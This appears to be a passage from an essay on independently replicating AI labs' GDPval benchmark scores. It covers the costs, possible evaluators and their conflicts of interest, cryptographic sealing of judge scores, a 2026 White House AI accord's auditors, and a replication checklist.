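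To check each of the 44 occupations to within five points, and not just the average, an outsider would need about 34,000 tasks.

### What it would cost

People's time is by far the largest expense. GDPval reports that a professional takes about seven hours to do a task and just over an hour to grade one comparison. The table is based on three graders each spending exactly one hour on one comparison per task. The rate of $100 an hour is also an assumption, chosen because it is easy to scale.

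| Plan | Doing the tasks | Grading | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade or rerun the 220 public tasks | 0 hours | 660 hours | $66,000 |
| Run 780 of OpenAI's private tasks | 0 hours | 2,340 hours | $234,000 |
| Write and run 780 new tasks | 5,460 hours | 2,340 hours | $780,000 |

The real costs would be higher, because the table leaves out recruiting people, writing and reviewing new requests, and managing the project.

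Running the model costs much less. An attempt at a task in Agents' Last Exam typically costs $3 to $10. At that rate, one attempt at each of 780 tasks would cost about $2,300 to $7,800, at most 1% of the cost of the largest plan. Each of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores cost $17,000 or more to produce, which is still small compared with the cost of paying hundreds of professionals for their time.

The number of graders per task should depend on whether the tasks already exist. If they do, one grader on each of 780 tasks is usually a better use of money than three graders on each of 260, because using more tasks reduces the error from both the choice of tasks and disagreement among graders. If someone has to spend seven hours producing each human file, a second or third grader adds comparatively little to the cost.

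AI graders could cut the cost of grading to almost nothing, which explains why Artificial Analysis can test so many models. Because these graders may share biases, a sensible compromise is to have them grade everything and pay professionals to check a random sample that includes every occupation.

### Who could do it

Epoch AI has experience replicating developers' scores on exams, and it explains its settings and errors in unusual detail. However, it would need a new network of graders for GDPval, and it has taken money from OpenAI and xAI. Artificial Analysis has the harness and can test a model on launch day, but it relies on AI judges. Vals AI, which tests models on legal, financial and tax work, has expertise in a few of GDPval's 44 occupations.

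The organisations best able to find graders may have the most awkward conflict of interest. Data companies such as Mercor and Surge AI already recruit professionals in many fields. But AI developers are natural customers for these companies' data, so the companies have a reason not to embarrass the developers.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for income. CAISI has already reproduced Chinese developers' exam scores and chosen its own tests in advance. It would have more authority than a small nonprofit to ask American companies for private tasks and older model versions. However, governments decide what their institutes work on, and they are likely to prioritize testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons over testing office work such as making slide decks. A public body might also hesitate to publish a result that hurts a major domestic company.

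Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings.

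In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's more detailed standard is too weak because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because it lets the evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to rate the current one favorably.

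Better disclosure rules could fix most of these problems, but not the last one. The best protection for broad evaluations is to require as little special access as possible. Anyone can run GDPval's public tasks on a commercially available model, and can regrade the work if the evaluator publishes it. Independence matters more when the tasks or the model are private, because readers then have to take the evaluator's word for the results.

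### Sealing a score before anyone can change it

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark*, propose a technical way to reduce the need for trust. An AI judge scores an answer while the identity of the model that wrote it is hidden. The judge's software then combines the score with a secret random number, scrambles them into a short code and posts the code on a public ledger. The code doesn't reveal the score, but any change to the score would produce a different code. The model's identity is revealed to the judge only after the code is posted. The judge then releases the score and the secret number, so anyone can check that they match the code.

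To show that judges should not be told which model wrote an answer, Pardasani and Singh had seven AI models grade answers to 58 questions, first without and then with the writer model's name. On politically sensitive questions about computer chips, the judge GLM 5.1 gave one model seven more points after seeing the name. But the evidence is thin, because on factual questions only one of 18 pairings of judge and model showed a statistically significant effect, about what chance alone would produce.

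The scheme also wouldn't have prevented most of the problems with developers' scores. It fixes a judge's verdict, but a developer could still run a benchmark five times in private and send only the best answers for judging. The ledger can prove when someone posted a score, but it can't rule out other scores they kept private.

The idea could be more useful at other points in a replication. A developer could post a code for its full set of answers on launch day and release the answers to outside graders later, so the graders would know that nobody had improved them in the meantime. The owner of a private benchmark could do the same with its tasks, and an outsider could do it with a plan that has to stay confidential until the test is over. None of this requires a blockchain, because a dated public web page would do if whoever posts the code can't alter the page.

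### Would the White House auditors check these scores?

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

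The auditors probably won't check scores like GDPval's. Their job is to assess controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and the risks the accord names are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor might therefore examine how a company measures its model's hacking ability. The accord doesn't cover product quality, such as whether the model writes better legal briefs than a lawyer.

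The accord is also voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could still include rules on how companies test and report capabilities.

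OpenAI's first steps also suggest a focus on safety. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, and presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors credible partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

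Safety evaluators want a different kind of access from what a replication needs. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often got to test only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. This seriously limits anyone looking for dangers that arise during development, but the final version is the right one for checking an advertised score, where the main problem is the lack of time.

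Auditors inside a company could use its logs to count the runs, effort levels and benchmarks that it tried but didn't publish, which no outside replication can do. Adding this check to an existing audit would cost little, and a company that wanted people to trust its scores could request it without waiting for a new rule.

### A checklist for replicating a broad evaluation

1. Write out the claim, with the model version, effort level, harness, set of tasks, type of grader and treatment of ties.
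2. Choose the tolerated difference, calculate how many tasks it requires, and publish the plan before the first run.
3. Ask the developer for its instructions and tools, every answer and verdict, and the number of runs it completed.
4. Obtain the tasks, record their version, and list any repairs or omissions.
5. Confirm that the model is the one the developer tested, and that customers can use the same settings.
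6. Recruit at least two qualified graders in every field, and disclose who paid for the test and who had to approve it.
7. Have the new graders judge some of the developer's original answers without knowing which they are.
8. Run the tasks in the developer's harness and, if money allows, in a shared one. Count the crashes, refusals and attempts that reached a limit.
9. Compare the results task by task, give the error range, and call the outcome a match, a mismatch or inconclusive by the rule in the plan.
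10. Publish the answers, the verdicts and all completed runs, or let a second independent body inspect them if the tasks must stay private.
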